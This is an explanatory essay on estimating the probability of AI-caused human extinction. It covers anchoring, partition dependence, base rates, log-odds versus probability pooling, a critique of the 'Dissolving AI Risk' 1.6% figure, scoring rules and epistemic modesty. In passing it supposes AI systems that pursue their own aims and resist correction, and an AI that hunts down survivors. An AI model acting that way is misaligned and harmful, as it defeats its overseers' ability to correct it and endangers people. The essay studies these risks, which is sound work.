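
"Extinction or no extinction" is like "a 2 or not a 2" when rolling a die. Extinction is one fairly specific outcome, while survival includes every future that has people in it. Swapping the two words would therefore change the information for anyone who understands them.

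One possible fix is to list the most finely divided outcomes and give each the same probability. A die has an obvious list, but the future doesn't, since you can always divide survival further by who governs or how many people are alive. Quantities that vary continuously have no finest list. Shackel's *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference* analyzes a case in which you draw a line at random across a circle and ask how likely it is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle that just fits inside. The probability is one third if you choose the line's endpoints uniformly at random, one half if you choose its distance from the center that way, and one quarter if you choose its midpoint that way.

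The physicist E. T. Jaynes defended the principle of indifference even in Bertrand's paradox, where the task is to find the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than a side of the inscribed equilateral triangle. The problem doesn't specify the circle's size or position, so the answer can't depend on them, and only a probability of one half meets this requirement. Jaynes's method needs a symmetry in what we know, and nobody has identified one between human extinction and human survival.

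### Why a 50% anchor contradicts itself

Someone might still use 50% as a rough safeguard without claiming that it follows from ignorance, but the safeguard fails if they apply it to every question.

Suppose someone gives a 60% probability to AI causing human extinction by 2100, 30% to people surviving but permanently losing control to AI, and 10% to neither. Exactly one of these must happen. With an anchor of 50%, the rule turns the three probabilities into 59%, 32% and 14%, which add up to 105%. The starting numbers make no difference, because for any three probabilities that add up to 100%,

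0.9 × (p₁ + p₂ + p₃) + 3 × 0.1 × 50% = 90% + 15% = 105%.

With n outcomes, the probabilities add up to 90% plus 5% for each outcome, which equals 100% only when there are two outcomes. With ten outcomes, they add up to 140%.

Someone who accepted these numbers would consider $5.90, $3.20 and $1.40 fair prices for three tickets that each pay $10 if the corresponding outcome happens. The three tickets cost $10.50 together and exactly one pays, so the buyer loses 50 cents whichever outcome happens.

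Dividing time into smaller pieces causes a bigger problem. Suppose someone thinks there is no risk of extinction in any of the next 30 years. If they adjust each year's estimate from 0% to 5%, the chance of extinction over the 30 years becomes 1 − 0.95^30, or about 79%. If they instead adjust their 30-year estimate, which is also 0%, the same rule gives 5%. Adjusting month by month would make extinction practically certain.

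The rule becomes consistent if the anchors are themselves a proper set of probabilities. Three anchors that add up to 100% contribute 10% in total, and the person's own estimates contribute the other 90%. Over time, an anchor of 5% for 30 years has to go with a yearly anchor of about 0.17%. Someone who starts from zero then gets 0.51% by adjusting each year and 0.50% by adjusting the whole period. (Even that small gap disappears if they adjust the chance that extinction happens in a given calendar year, instead of the yearly risk for people who are still alive.)

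Equal shares meet this condition for any one list of outcomes, but extinction's share depends on the list. It is 50% on a list of two outcomes, 33% on a list of three and 20% on a list of five. Ben's estimate would become 5.1%, 3.4% or 2.1%. He could lower his estimate of extinction by dividing survival into more kinds, without learning anything about AI.

### How people drift toward equal shares

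People make a similar adjustment without meaning to. *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (Fox and Clemen, 2005) suggests that when people spread probability over a list, they begin with equal shares and then don't adjust enough for what they know. Their answers therefore depend on how someone has divided the possibilities, an effect psychologists call partition dependence. *Partition Dependence in Decision Analysis, Resource Allocation, and Consumer Choice* (Fox, Bardolet and Lieb, 2005) describes experiments in which researchers asked about the same event with different lists.

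| Event | Median probability when the event is one category | Median probability when the event is split |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jakarta stock index ends the year at 4,000 or below | 25% (one category of four) | 75% (three of four) |
| NASDAQ index ends the year at 4,000 or below | 25% (one of four) | 50% (three of four) |
| Decision Analysis Society has over 1,000 members in five years | 12% (one of five) | 27% (four of five) |

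MBA students answered the first two questions. They typically rated their knowledge of the Jakarta index at 0 out of 10, and their median answers exactly matched the equal shares. Their greater knowledge of the NASDAQ, which they rated at 7, reduced the effect but left a difference of 25 points. The people in the bottom row belonged to the society in question and studied decision analysis, a field that relies on eliciting good probabilities from other people.

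Reminding people of a possibility can't fully explain this. In 1978, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein found that when they removed named reasons for a car not starting, such as a dead battery, and left them to "all other problems", the probability people gave that category rose by less than it should have. Perhaps people forgot about the reasons that were no longer named. To test this, Fox and Clemen asked how likely it was that a business school other than Wharton would come top of the next ranking. Naming Chicago, Harvard, Kellogg and Stanford inside one category did not raise the estimate, but giving each school its own category did.

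The wording of a question can bring a set of possible outcomes to mind without listing them. University of Chicago undergraduates gave a median probability of 30% that Sunday would be hotter than any other day next week, which sounds like a yes-or-no question. The median was 15% when the question was whether next week's highest temperature would fall on Sunday, which brings seven days to mind. Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated this with 603 Americans and got medians of about 24% and 15%. Most of the effects they found were smaller than the original ones. They found no clear effect on estimates of whether IBM would be the best performer of 30 stocks, and the wording didn't change how many people chose a hypothetical bet on IBM. The evidence that wording affects the probabilities people state is therefore stronger than the evidence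 that it affects their choices.

Enke and Graeber (2019), in *Cognitive Uncertainty*, tested the effect using a question with a correct answer. A computer picked bag A or bag B according to known odds and showed people some balls from that bag. They then estimated the probability that it was bag A. For another group, the researchers replaced bag B with nine bags that had the same contents and split its probability among them. This left the correct answer for bag A unchanged, but lowered the probability it would have if all the bags were equally likely from 50% to 10%. Estimates for bag A were almost four percentage points lower on average in this group, and the difference was larger among people who were less sure that they had answered correctly.

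Leaning toward equal shares can be reasonable. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* explains it with a model in which people recall a limited number of cases and combine them with an even starting point. Someone who can think of only a few cases should stay close to that starting point. But in these experiments, whoever wrote the list set the starting point.

By the same mechanism, a questionnaire about AI that offers "extinction" and "survival" would tend to pull unsure people toward 50%, and one that lists extinction among ten possible futures would tend to pull them toward 10%. Their estimates may also already be partly moderated. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* models a judged probability as a weighted mix of the support for an event and a prior belief, the same form as Ana's and Ben's rule. If that model is right, someone who deliberately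 moves toward 50% may be adding to an adjustment they already made without noticing.

### What natural extinction rates measure

Ben could argue that a humble person should start from how often species die out. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses the age of humanity to put a ceiling on the risk from all natural causes, including ones nobody has thought of. If the risk is μ per year, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). Our species has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the risk were 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of lasting that long would be only one in a million, so the real risk is almost certainly lower. Less cautious assumptions give lower ceilings. The table applies the ceilings to the 74 years that remain until the end of 2100.

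| Survival record | Chance of such a record at the ceiling | Yearly ceiling | Ceiling until 2100 | Ben's result with this anchor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Homo sapiens*, 200,000 years | 1 in a million | 1 in 14,000 | 0.53% | 0.14% |
| *Homo sapiens*, 200,000 years | 1 in 10 | 1 in 87,000 | 0.085% | 0.099% |
| The genus *Homo*, 2 million years | 1 in 10 | 1 in 870,000 | 0.0085% | 0.091% |

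Ben could use this research to raise or lower his estimate, depending on how cautious a ceiling he wants. These figures are ceilings rather than best guesses, and the natural risk may be far lower than any of them. Estimates for mammals range from 1.8 extinctions per million species a year, based on fossils, to a rate almost 80 times lower, based on genetic family trees. De Vos, Joppa and colleagues (2015), in *Estimating the normal background rate of species extinction*, argue that the usual benchmark of one extinction per million species a year is substantially too high.

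Only survivors can make this argument, as in the collider case, so our long record might reflect luck. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reply that if extinction were frequent, the few species that survived to invent science would mostly have done so quickly and would have short histories. In their simplest model, correcting for this selection effect raises the ceiling by less than a factor of two. The correction would matter much more if science could not have arisen early, but they find that implausible because some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before such behavior became widespread in Europe.

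More seriously, the anchor concerns the wrong causes. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say their ceilings apply only to risks that have stayed the same or declined over human history. Humanity's survival through two hundred thousand years without AI is no evidence about how dangerous AI is. As an example of a risk the ceilings don't cover, they cite the Cuban Missile Crisis, when President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, the risk of extinction that year was more than four times their most cautious ceiling.

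The record does offer some evidence that people are hard to wipe out. Communities in South Africa thrived both before and after the largest volcanic eruption of the past two million years. *Extinction of the human species* notes that a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone across the wide range of environments people live in. This could be a good reason for Ben to give accidental extinction a low probability. It is less reassuring about an AI that tries to kill everyone, because such an AI could search for survivors.

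### Earlier technologies and stronger rivals

The history of technology seems more relevant to the question than the history of volcanoes. No invention has wiped out humanity so far, and Laplace's rule of succession converts such a record into a probability. After N cases without a disaster, the chance of one in the next case is 1/(N+2). The rule assumes that every possible rate of disaster was equally likely initially, so before any cases are observed, it puts the chance of disaster at 50%.

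The result depends mainly on what counts as a case. If only nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens count, because they could plausibly kill everyone, N is 2 and the anchor is 25%. With a hundred major inventions, the anchor is about 1%, and with 10,000 inventions, including the bicycle and the zipper, it is 0.01%. Ben's estimate would end up at 2.6%, 0.19% or 0.091%, respectively. The longest list has the most data, but most of it comes from inventions that nobody had reason to fear.

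People who expect catastrophe often prefer the comparison with the arrival of humans because a powerful AI, unlike a zipper, might have aims. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues note that our lineage probably drove some other hominins (our extinct human relatives) to extinction, and none of the others is alive today. An anchor based on the fate of these hominins would be close to 100%, but with no time limit, since the Neanderthals took thousands of years to disappear after modern humans reached Europe.

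Other animals have done better. *Vertebrates on the brink as indicators of biological annihilation* reports that about 543 vertebrate species are known to have disappeared since 1900, or about 1.8% of the 29,400 species evaluated. At the paper's background rate of two extinctions per 10,000 species a century, only about seven would have been lost. Humans have therefore greatly increased the extinction rate, but an anchor based on the average vertebrate would still be only about 2%. Choosing between 2% and nearly 100% means deciding whether people facing AI would be more like the average vertebrate or more like Neanderthals.

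If the comparison is with encounters between human societies, the value also depends on which outcome is counted. The Aztecs lost their empire within three years of the Spanish landing in 1519, but more than a million people still speak their language. This case supports moving toward a high probability of losing control to a stronger power, but a low probability of extinction.

### The median forecaster

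A panel's median has one large advantage over these historical rates, because the panelists could consider what people know about AI. Ben would end up at 0.39% if he used the 2022 tournament's expert median of 3% as the anchor, or at 0.13% if he used the superforecasters' median of 0.38%. Ana would end up at about 89% with either anchor. The researchers' 5% in the first table fits Ana and Ben's question less well, because that survey included permanent disempowerment and had no deadline.

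Medians can also fail to add up. Suppose three panelists judge the same three outcomes as before:

| | Extinction | Loss of control | Neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First panelist | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Second panelist | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| Third panelist | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| Median | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Each panelist's estimates are consistent, but the medians add up to only 30%. Means don't have this problem, and would be 33% for each outcome here. But a few high estimates can raise a mean a lot, as they did in the 2023 survey.

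Panelists may shift their estimates toward an equal probability for each listed outcome, as other people do. If they do, and the form lists two outcomes, their estimates of an unlikely event will tend to be too high. Superforecasters may resist this bias better than most people, but the decision analysts in Fox and Clemen's experiment showed it despite knowing a good deal about probability.

### What evidence could favor an anchor

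The best evidence would be a long record of similar estimates, but nobody has one for threats to humanity. If Ben had given 0.1% to each of 1,000 separate threats, the 50% anchor would lead him to expect about 51 of them to happen, the 5% anchor about six, and the 0.01% anchor about one. A count of the threats that did happen would rule out at least one of these anchors.

Without a track record, an anchor must at least describe the same outcome and deadline as the estimate, and belong to a set of probabilities that add up to 100%. These requirements rule out a blanket 50%, and they rule out natural extinction rates because those leave out AI. They don't determine whether the anchor should come from comparisons with zippers or Neanderthals, or from superforecasters' estimates.

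The choice of anchor depends on how AI systems behave as they become more powerful. If they keep following people's directions, earlier technologies are the better comparison, and a low anchor makes sense. If they begin to pursue their own aims and resist correction, the comparison with a stronger species becomes more convincing. Ana and Ben probably already disagree about this, so each is likely to find it more natural to choose the anchor that suits their present estimate. They could reduce this bias by writing down now which observations would make them switch anchors.

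The advice to move toward "the middle" doesn't specify which value to move toward. The midpoint of the percentage scale is 50%, but the median estimate was 5% among researchers in the 2023 survey and 0.38% among superforecasters. Someone whose estimate is 2% would have to raise it to approach either of the first two values and lower it to approach the third.

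## Moderating on the probability scale and on the log-odds scale

Two people who agree on an anchor and its weight can still reach estimates that differ by a factor of 25 if one averages probabilities and the other averages log-odds.

Suppose Ana and Ben both give 10% of the weight to an anchor of 50%. That anchor is hard to defend, but it keeps the arithmetic simple because its log-odds are zero. As before, this moves Ana's probability to 94.1% and Ben's to 5.1% on the probability scale.

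On the log-odds scale, they first convert their estimates to log-odds, which are 4.60 and −6.91, and then take the same weighted average:

Ana: 0.9 × 4.60 + 0.1 × 0 = 4.14

Ben: 0.9 × (−6.91) + 0.1 × 0 = −6.22.

To convert back, they raise e to these powers. Ana gets odds of about 63 to 1, or 98.4%, and Ben gets about 1 to 500, or 0.2%. (This is the recalibration formula with a γ of 0.9 and a τ of zero.)

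| Starting estimate | After moderating on the probability scale | After moderating on the log-odds scale |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 99% (Ana) | 94.1% | 98.4% |
| 0.1% (Ben) | 5.1% | 0.2% |
| 0.0001% | 5.0% | 0.0004% |
| 0% | 5% | 0% |

On the probability scale, giving the anchor a weight of 10% keeps every estimate between 5% and 95%, however good the evidence. The log-odds scale has no such limits. To get from 0.1% to 5.1% on that scale, Ben would have to give the anchor a weight of 58%. Which scale he should use depends on the kind of mistake he is trying to allow for.

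### Not knowing which model is right

Suppose Ben has two models of how AI will develop. He is 90% sure of the first, which implies a 0.1% chance of extinction. If it is wrong, the second is right, and it implies a 50% chance. Ben should combine these using the law of total probability, which is also the basis of the argument-failure formula, rather than by averaging log-odds. His overall probability is then 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50%, or about 5.1%.

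This reasoning assumes that exactly one of the models is right and that Ben's weights are his probabilities for each. It also assumes that he would assign 0.1% or 50% if he knew which one was right. If he chose 50% only out of a vague wish to be humble, he has no second model to average with.

The forum essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* describes a case with experts in place of models. One expert is well calibrated and has taken account of all the available information, the others add nothing, and you can't tell which expert is the good one, even after hearing their probabilities. The best estimate is then the average of those probabilities.

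The condition about hearing their numbers is easy to break. One reader of the essay imagines ten people estimating the chance that a lottery ticket wins. Nine say one in 100 million and the tenth says one in ten. The average is about one in 100, which would make the ticket well worth buying. But anyone who knows how lotteries work can tell that the tenth person is wrong and should give that person's estimate almost no weight.

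Another reader replies with a case that has the same ten numbers and the opposite answer. Ten people estimate the chance that you will catch a virus containing a certain genetic sequence within the next year. Nine of them calculate from the length of the sequence that this is very unlikely. The tenth has looked up the sequence and found that every known variant of the Covid virus contains it. No formula that uses only the ten numbers can give the right answer in both cases.

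### Misjudging the strength of the evidence

Suppose that Ben has no rival model and is only unsure how strong his evidence is. He might think an observation is ten times more likely if AI is safe when it is only five times more likely. Such mistakes multiply or divide the odds, so they add to or subtract from the log-odds. If Ben judged the same evidence many times and overestimated its strength as often as he underestimated it, the average of his log-odds would be about right.

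He has only one judgment, but he can still correct it if he knows how noisy his judgments are. Assume that the correct log-odds for questions like this one follow a bell curve centered on the anchor, and that Ben's errors follow a bell curve centered on zero and don't depend on the correct answer. The best estimate of the correct log-odds then gives the anchor a weight of

w = (variance of the errors) / (variance of the errors + variance of the correct log-odds).

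A weight of 10% is right if the standard deviation of the correct log-odds is three times that of the errors. For example, the standard deviations might be 3 and 1, and an error of 1 multiplies or divides the odds by 2.7. Nobody has measured either standard deviation for forecasts of human extinction.

Even if those numbers were right, 0.2% would be slightly too low. That figure comes from Ben's best guess at the correct log-odds, which is still uncertain, with a standard deviation of about 0.95. He has to average the probabilities across all the possible log-odds, and the high probabilities raise the average more than the low ones reduce it. The result is about 0.31% for Ben and 97.6% for Ana. So Ben should correct his reading of the evidence in log-odds, then average probabilities to account for his remaining uncertainty.

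### Pooling opinions

A third person who gives Ana's and Ben's opinions equal weight would get 49.6% by averaging their probabilities and 23.9% by averaging their log-odds. Statisticians call the first method linear pooling and the second logarithmic pooling.

Logarithmic pooling amounts to averaging the strength of the experts' evidence, as *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) explains. This makes sense if the experts have seen the same evidence and disagree about how strong it is. If each has separate evidence, whoever combines their forecasts should add up the evidence instead of averaging, which is the reason for extremizing.

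The best method can also depend on how the forecast is scored. In *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021), Neyman and Roughgarden pair linear pooling with the squared-error (Brier) score and logarithmic pooling with the logarithmic score, in which the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome.

Ana's and Ben's estimates illustrate the match. Suppose the third person wants to be sure of doing better than someone who adopts one of the two estimates at random. With squared error, a forecast of 49.6% has an expected advantage of 0.245 whether or not humanity goes extinct. Any other forecast would do worse in one of the two cases. With the logarithmic score, the corresponding forecast is 23.9%, with an expected advantage of 2.03 in both cases.

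Linear pooling is far more common, although *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) cites evidence that logarithmic pooling often does better. A reader of *Average probabilities, not log odds* ran a simulation that suggests one reason. The simulated experts watched the same stream of evidence, but each stopped at a random time. Those who stopped later knew more and had usually reached more extreme probabilities. Averaging log-odds gives extreme probabilities more influence, so it beat averaging probabilities.

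But an extreme probability doesn't always reflect more knowledge. The essay's example is a forecast of the next 20 tosses of a coin. One expert gives every possible sequence the same chance, about one in a million, while another gives one particular sequence a 10% chance. The second expert's number is less extreme, but only that expert seems to know something unusual about the coin. Similarly, how much evidence Ben's 0.1% reflects depends on the probability he started from, and if he started at 0.1%, he may have no evidence.

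Averaging log-odds can also give probabilities that don't add up to 100% when there are more than two outcomes. Suppose exactly one of A, B and C will happen, and three experts each give 50% to a different one and 25% to each of the others. Averaging their log-odds gives about 32.5% for each outcome, or about 97% in total. You could scale these numbers up to total 100%, but then your probability for A would depend on whether you had also asked about B and C. Averaging probabilities gives one third for each without any adjustment.

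### The 1.6% estimate in "Dissolving AI Risk"

In 2022 Alex Bates, a health economist who posts online as Froolow, estimated in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* that artificial general intelligence, once invented, would have about a 1.6% chance of getting out of control and permanently disempowering humanity. The essay later won a third prize of $25,000 in a contest for challenges to Open Philanthropy's views on AI, although Schukraft's *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (2023) notes that the judges did not endorse every conclusion in the winning entries.

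Bates surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk. They gave a probability for each of six steps toward catastrophe, assuming the earlier steps had happened. The steps included safe systems being much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive, and an unsafe system becoming powerful enough to disempower roughly everyone. Multiplying the average answers for the six steps gave 18.7%.

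Bates thought this ignored how much people disagreed about each step, and borrowed a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used to study why we see no signs of aliens. A computer picked one person's answer at random for each of the six steps, multiplied the answers together, and repeated this 5,000 times. A single low answer makes the product small, and high answers can't make up for it because none can exceed 100%. About half of the products were below 3%, but about 5% were 50% or more. The headline figure of 1.6% is the geometric mean of the products' odds, converted to a probability, which is the same as averaging their log-odds and converting back.

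Bates treats each product as the level of risk in a world we might be living in. But if we don't know which world is ours, we have to average the probabilities, and the ordinary average of the 5,000 products is about 9.7%. Zach Stein-Perlman argues in a comment on Schukraft's announcement that this should have been the headline number. Bates's results rule out 1.6% as the overall probability, because a 5% chance of living in a world where the risk is at least 50% contributes at least 2.5%.

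The mistake is easier to see with only two worlds. Suppose they are equally likely, and the risk is 0.1% in one and 50% in the other. Among 2,000 planets, half like each world, we would expect one catastrophe in the first group and 500 in the second, which is 501 out of 2,000, or about 25%. The geometric mean of the two probabilities is only 2.2%, and the geometric mean of the odds gives 3.1%, so an insurer who priced policies for these planets at either figure would not collect enough to cover the expected claims.

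The method works better for aliens because the question there is whether any exist, and the average number of civilizations is a poor guide to that. Bates quotes an example of Scott Alexander's in which God flips a coin and creates either ten billion alien civilizations or none. The average is five billion, but there is still a 50% chance that we are alone. In Bates's simulation, each result is already the probability of a catastrophe, and we want to know the average of those results.

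Bates cared more about the spread of results than about the 1.6%. If we probably live in a fairly safe world but might live in a very dangerous one, finding out which would be valuable. This argument doesn't depend on the geometric mean, but it assumes that the disagreement among 42 people is a good guide to the worlds we might be in, which is doubtful.

Jaime Sevilla, who also tested extremizing on Metaculus questions, thinks the essay's main fault is treating people's answers to the six steps as independent. Suppose one person gives 90% for every step and another gives 20%. Multiplying each person's own answers gives 53% and 0.006%, which average 27%. If a computer instead picks one of the two people's answers at random for each step, the products average only 2.8%, because most include several of the second person's low answers. Bates concedes in the essay that the method is fragile if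 the steps are correlated.

After readers raised this problem, Bates also multiplied each person's own answers. The table shows how much the result depends on the method.

| How to combine the 42 people's answers | Probability of catastrophe |
| --- | --- |
| Ask for the overall probability, then average the log-odds | 23.2% |
| Average the log-odds for each step, then multiply | 18.7% |
| Multiply each person's own answers, then average the probabilities | 17.3% |
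| Mix people's answers at random and multiply, then average the probabilities | 9.7% |
| Multiply each person's own answers, then average the log-odds | 2.3% |
| Mix people's answers at random and multiply, then average the log-odds | 1.6% |

Sevilla would use the method in the fifth row, because he sees the survey as a set of opinions to pool and not as a list of possible worlds. He points out that when ten experts' probabilities are averaged, a single dissenter can keep the result above a tenth of the dissenter's own estimate, no matter how low the others go. That worry is reasonable, but when Bates asked the same people directly for the overall probability, the same kind of averaging as in the fifth row gave a result ten times as high, so they would not recognize 2.3% as their view. Perhaps a few very low answers to single steps pulled down the fifth row, or perhaps people found it hard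 to assume that each earlier step had already happened.

### Scores barely register the difference

Suppose 0.1% is the right probability and Ben moderates it to 5.1%. On average, this raises his squared error by the square of the difference between the two probabilities, which is 0.05², or 0.0025. Saying 55% when 50% was right would raise it by the same amount.

The logarithmic score is more sensitive to errors in small probabilities. If p is the right probability and s is the stated one, the expected extra penalty is

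p × ln(p/s) + (1−p) × ln((1−p)/(1−s)).

| Right probability | Stated probability | Extra squared error | Extra logarithmic penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 55% | 0.0025 | 0.005 |
| 0.1% | 5.1% | 0.0025 | 0.047 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.000001 | 0.0003 |
| 5.1% | 0.1% | 0.0025 | 0.15 |
| 5.1% | 0.0001% | 0.0026 | 0.50 |

With squared error, Ben's penalty is the same whether he says 5.1% when 0.1% is right or 0.1% when 5.1% is right. With the logarithmic score, the penalty for understating the risk is about three times as large as the penalty for overstating it. In the last two rows, where the right answer is 5.1%, going from 0.1% down to one in a million hardly affects Ben's squared error but more than triples his logarithmic penalty.

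Both scores give the best expected result to someone who states the right probability, so moderating a forecast does not in itself improve the expected score. The scores also don't depend on the stakes. The same error of five percentage points receives the same penalty whether the forecast is about rain or extinction.

### Decisions depend on expected losses

Expected losses are proportional to the probability. With about 8 billion people alive, a 0.1% chance of extinction means an expected loss of 8 million lives. A 5.1% chance means about 410 million, roughly fifty times as many, while 0.2% means 16 million.

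Suppose governments could remove the risk entirely by delaying AI, but the delay would hold back new medicines and so cause 50 million deaths. If we count only people alive today, the delay is worthwhile when the risk is above about 0.6%. Ben would oppose it at 0.1% or 0.2% but support it at 5.1%, so his decision would depend on which scale he used, even though he has learned nothing new about AI. The scale would not matter if the delay caused 5 million deaths, because he would support it at all three estimates, or if it caused a billion, because he would oppose it at all three.

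Of the two possible mistakes, underestimating the risk is worse. If governments act on 0.1% when the risk is really 5.1%, they lose about 360 million more lives than they needed to. With the two figures reversed, they lose 42 million more than they can expect to save. This is a good reason to take precautions when the probability is uncertain, but the calculation already includes the size of the losses, so raising the probability to be safe would count them twice.

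Ana's expected losses hardly change on either scale, but her chance of survival rises from 1% to 5.9% on the probability scale or 1.6% on the log-odds scale. That could affect decisions that are only worthwhile if people survive, such as whether to save for retirement.

*Average probabilities, not log odds* argues that probabilities are the right scale for decisions. Suppose one expert puts the risk of a disaster at 10% and another at 0.1%. The average probability is about 5%, and it stays there if the second expert says one in a trillion instead. Averaging log-odds gives about 1% in the first case and one in three million in the second. If each expert has a 50% chance of being right, the chance of disaster is still at least 5%, and it would be reckless to ignore it just because the second expert gave a lower number.

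An average probability for one period can still mislead people about a longer one. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is equally likely to be 5% every year or 0.1% every year. The chance of a catastrophe next year is then 2.55%, which is the right number for deciding on emergency measures now. The expected wait is 20 years in the first case and 1,000 in the second, so the average is 510 years, the same as with a constant yearly risk of about 0.2%. With a constant yearly risk of 2.55%, it would be only about 39 years. The average wait is longer than that because each year without a catastrophe makes the lower risk more likely, so 2.55% is right only for the first year.

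## Disagreement, self-doubt and the refusal to give a number

Suppose Ben is as clever, careful and well informed as Ana. Each has heard all of the other's arguments, yet one still puts the probability of AI catastrophe at 0.1% and the other at 99%. Many people think this disagreement alone should make both of them less sure.

### Splitting the difference

Gregory Lewis, a researcher on biological risks, illustrates his argument in *In defence of epistemic modesty* with a dispute about a tree. Adam is 80% sure that it is an oak, and Beatrice is 40% sure. They are equally good judges and have shared all their reasons. Oliver, who knows nothing about trees, should settle on 60%, because he has no reason to favor either of them. If they disagreed about 10,000 trees, he would do better by taking the midpoint than by leaning toward the same person every time. Adam and Beatrice also know that they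 are equally reliable, so they should move to 60% too. Adam's close look at the leaves gives him no extra reason to favor his own estimate, because he already took the leaves into account when he arrived at 80%.

Lewis admits that the midpoint isn't always right. In an example he takes from Hal Finney, two coins land out of sight. You learn only that the first came up heads, and a friend learns only that the second did. Each of you gives a 50% chance that both are heads. When you hear your friend's number, you should go to 100%, because your friend would have said 0% if the second coin had come up tails. Averaging suits Adam and Beatrice because they have the same evidence and differ only in how they weigh it.

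It is also unclear how many people Ana should average with. If one equal can move her estimate halfway to his, thousands of others could move it almost anywhere. Thinking Complete's *Epistemic modesty*, a 2017 blog post, raises this puzzle and suggests treating each person you meet as a sample from everyone with an opinion. Ana already knew that many informed people think as Ben does, so meeting one more of them should barely change her estimate. She would need to know whose judgment is as good as hers and how opinion is spread among those people.

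### Epistemic modesty and its critics

Lewis defends a strong form of modesty, in which you give your own view no more weight than that of any one peer. In practice, this means finding the relevant experts and believing what they agree on. If they disagree, it means having little confidence in any answer.

Modesty can require an extreme probability rather than a moderate one. Lewis puts the chance that anyone has achieved cold fusion at about 1 in 100,000, and the chance that extrasensory perception is real at about one in a million, because scientists overwhelmingly reject both. If experts on AI were nearly unanimous that the danger was negligible, a modest person would hold a credence like Ben's.

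The experts aren't unanimous, and it is hard to say who they are. Lewis describes someone in the early 1940s asking whether vastly more powerful explosives are coming. Explosives experts would probably have said no, and the physicists on the Manhattan Project would have said yes. Someone asking about AI similarly has to choose between AI researchers and superforecasters, whose median probabilities of extinction in the 2022 tournament differed eightfold. Lewis concedes that choosing among groups of experts starts to look like judging the question yourself. He says modesty offers "a counsel of despair" in a field with no agreement and no way to tell which camp sees more clearly.

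Modesty can also corrupt the evidence it relies on. Suppose Beatrice moves from 40% to 60% and tells people only the new number. Charlie, whose own reading of the evidence is 40%, averages it with Adam's 80% and Beatrice's 60% and gets 60%. If he had averaged everyone's original readings, he would have got 53%. Lewis's advice to publish your own reading rather than your all-things-considered credence is meant to prevent this. If AI researchers all adjusted their survey answers to match the previous survey more closely, the new survey would partly measure the old one's results. If everyone only deferred, nobody would find out when the experts were wrong.

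Yudkowsky argues against modesty in his 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria*. He says institutions full of capable people often fail because nobody in them gains by fixing the problem, so an outsider can sometimes do better. One of his examples is the Bank of Japan, whose policy he had criticized for years before it changed course and the economy improved. In another, he built his wife a much brighter light box than usual, and it relieved her winter depression after standard treatment had failed. He thinks people should spend most of their time on the question at hand and much less on how far to trust their own judgment.

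He also argues that modesty leads to absurd conclusions. People who are dreaming usually believe they are awake. If you spend a third of your life asleep, and you judge only by how often people with that belief are right, you should think there is about a one in three chance that you are asleep now. But you are entitled to use the details that distinguish waking from dreaming, even though a dreamer couldn't. Ana could similarly say that her argument has details that other predictions of doom lacked.

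In Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2017), Scott Alexander replies that the point of modesty is to avoid blunders, not to achieve great things. His father left every time-share presentation convinced that he should buy a time-share, and eventually learned to distrust the feeling because nearly everyone who bought one regretted it. Alexander also recalls three psychiatric patients who each believed he was Jesus and could see that the other two were deluded, but not that he was too. Alexander grants that Yudkowsky's readers probably reason better than most people, but compares Yudkowsky's advice to an investment guide that tells people to buy lots of stocks and is suitable only for Warren Buffett.

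Yudkowsky accepts deference to particular people who have shown better judgment than his. His disagreement with Lewis is therefore largely about how often a confident dissenter turns out to be right. Lewis thinks that even the best contrarians are wrong more often than not, though they do better than chance. Neither offers a count, as Lewis relies on his impression and Yudkowsky on a handful of successes that he picked himself.

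### The pilot who may be short of oxygen

In philosophy, higher-order evidence is evidence about how reliable your own reasoning is, and disagreement is one source of it. *A Dilemma for Calibrationism* (Schoenfield 2015) uses a standard example in which a pilot works out from the gauges that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. Ground control then warns her that at her altitude, lack of oxygen impairs pilots' reasoning without their noticing, and that they get such calculations right only half the time. Most people think she should now be about 50% confident that she has enough fuel, even though the warning contains no information about the fuel.

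The view Schoenfield calls calibrationism, that your credence should match your expected reliability, explains this. If pilots in the same position were right 60% of the time, the pilot should be 60% confident. White (2009), in *On treating oneself and others as thermometers*, examines a similar idea, that you should treat your own beliefs as an outsider would, as readings from a fallible instrument. He doubts that our position as thermometers is as bad as it seems.

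Calibrationists add a second rule, that a person must estimate her reliability without using the reasoning in doubt. Without this rule, an overconfident pilot could reason that she has enough fuel, note that this is what she concluded, and infer that she got it right this time. For the same reason, Ana can't dismiss Ben as a poor judge merely because she thinks he is wrong about AI.

Schoenfield argues that both main versions of calibrationism fail. In the first, you give your conclusion a credence equal to your reliability. If someone with an excellent record of reasoning about coins sees 100 heads in a row and concludes that the next toss will be tails, this version makes that silly belief rational. In the second, which Horowitz and Sliwa defend, you give that credence to whatever the evidence really supports. If a pilot who is 60% reliable misreads her gauges and concludes that she has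 enough fuel, she should be 60% confident that she does *not*. Ana and Ben can't apply this version until they settle what the evidence about AI supports, which is what they disagree about.

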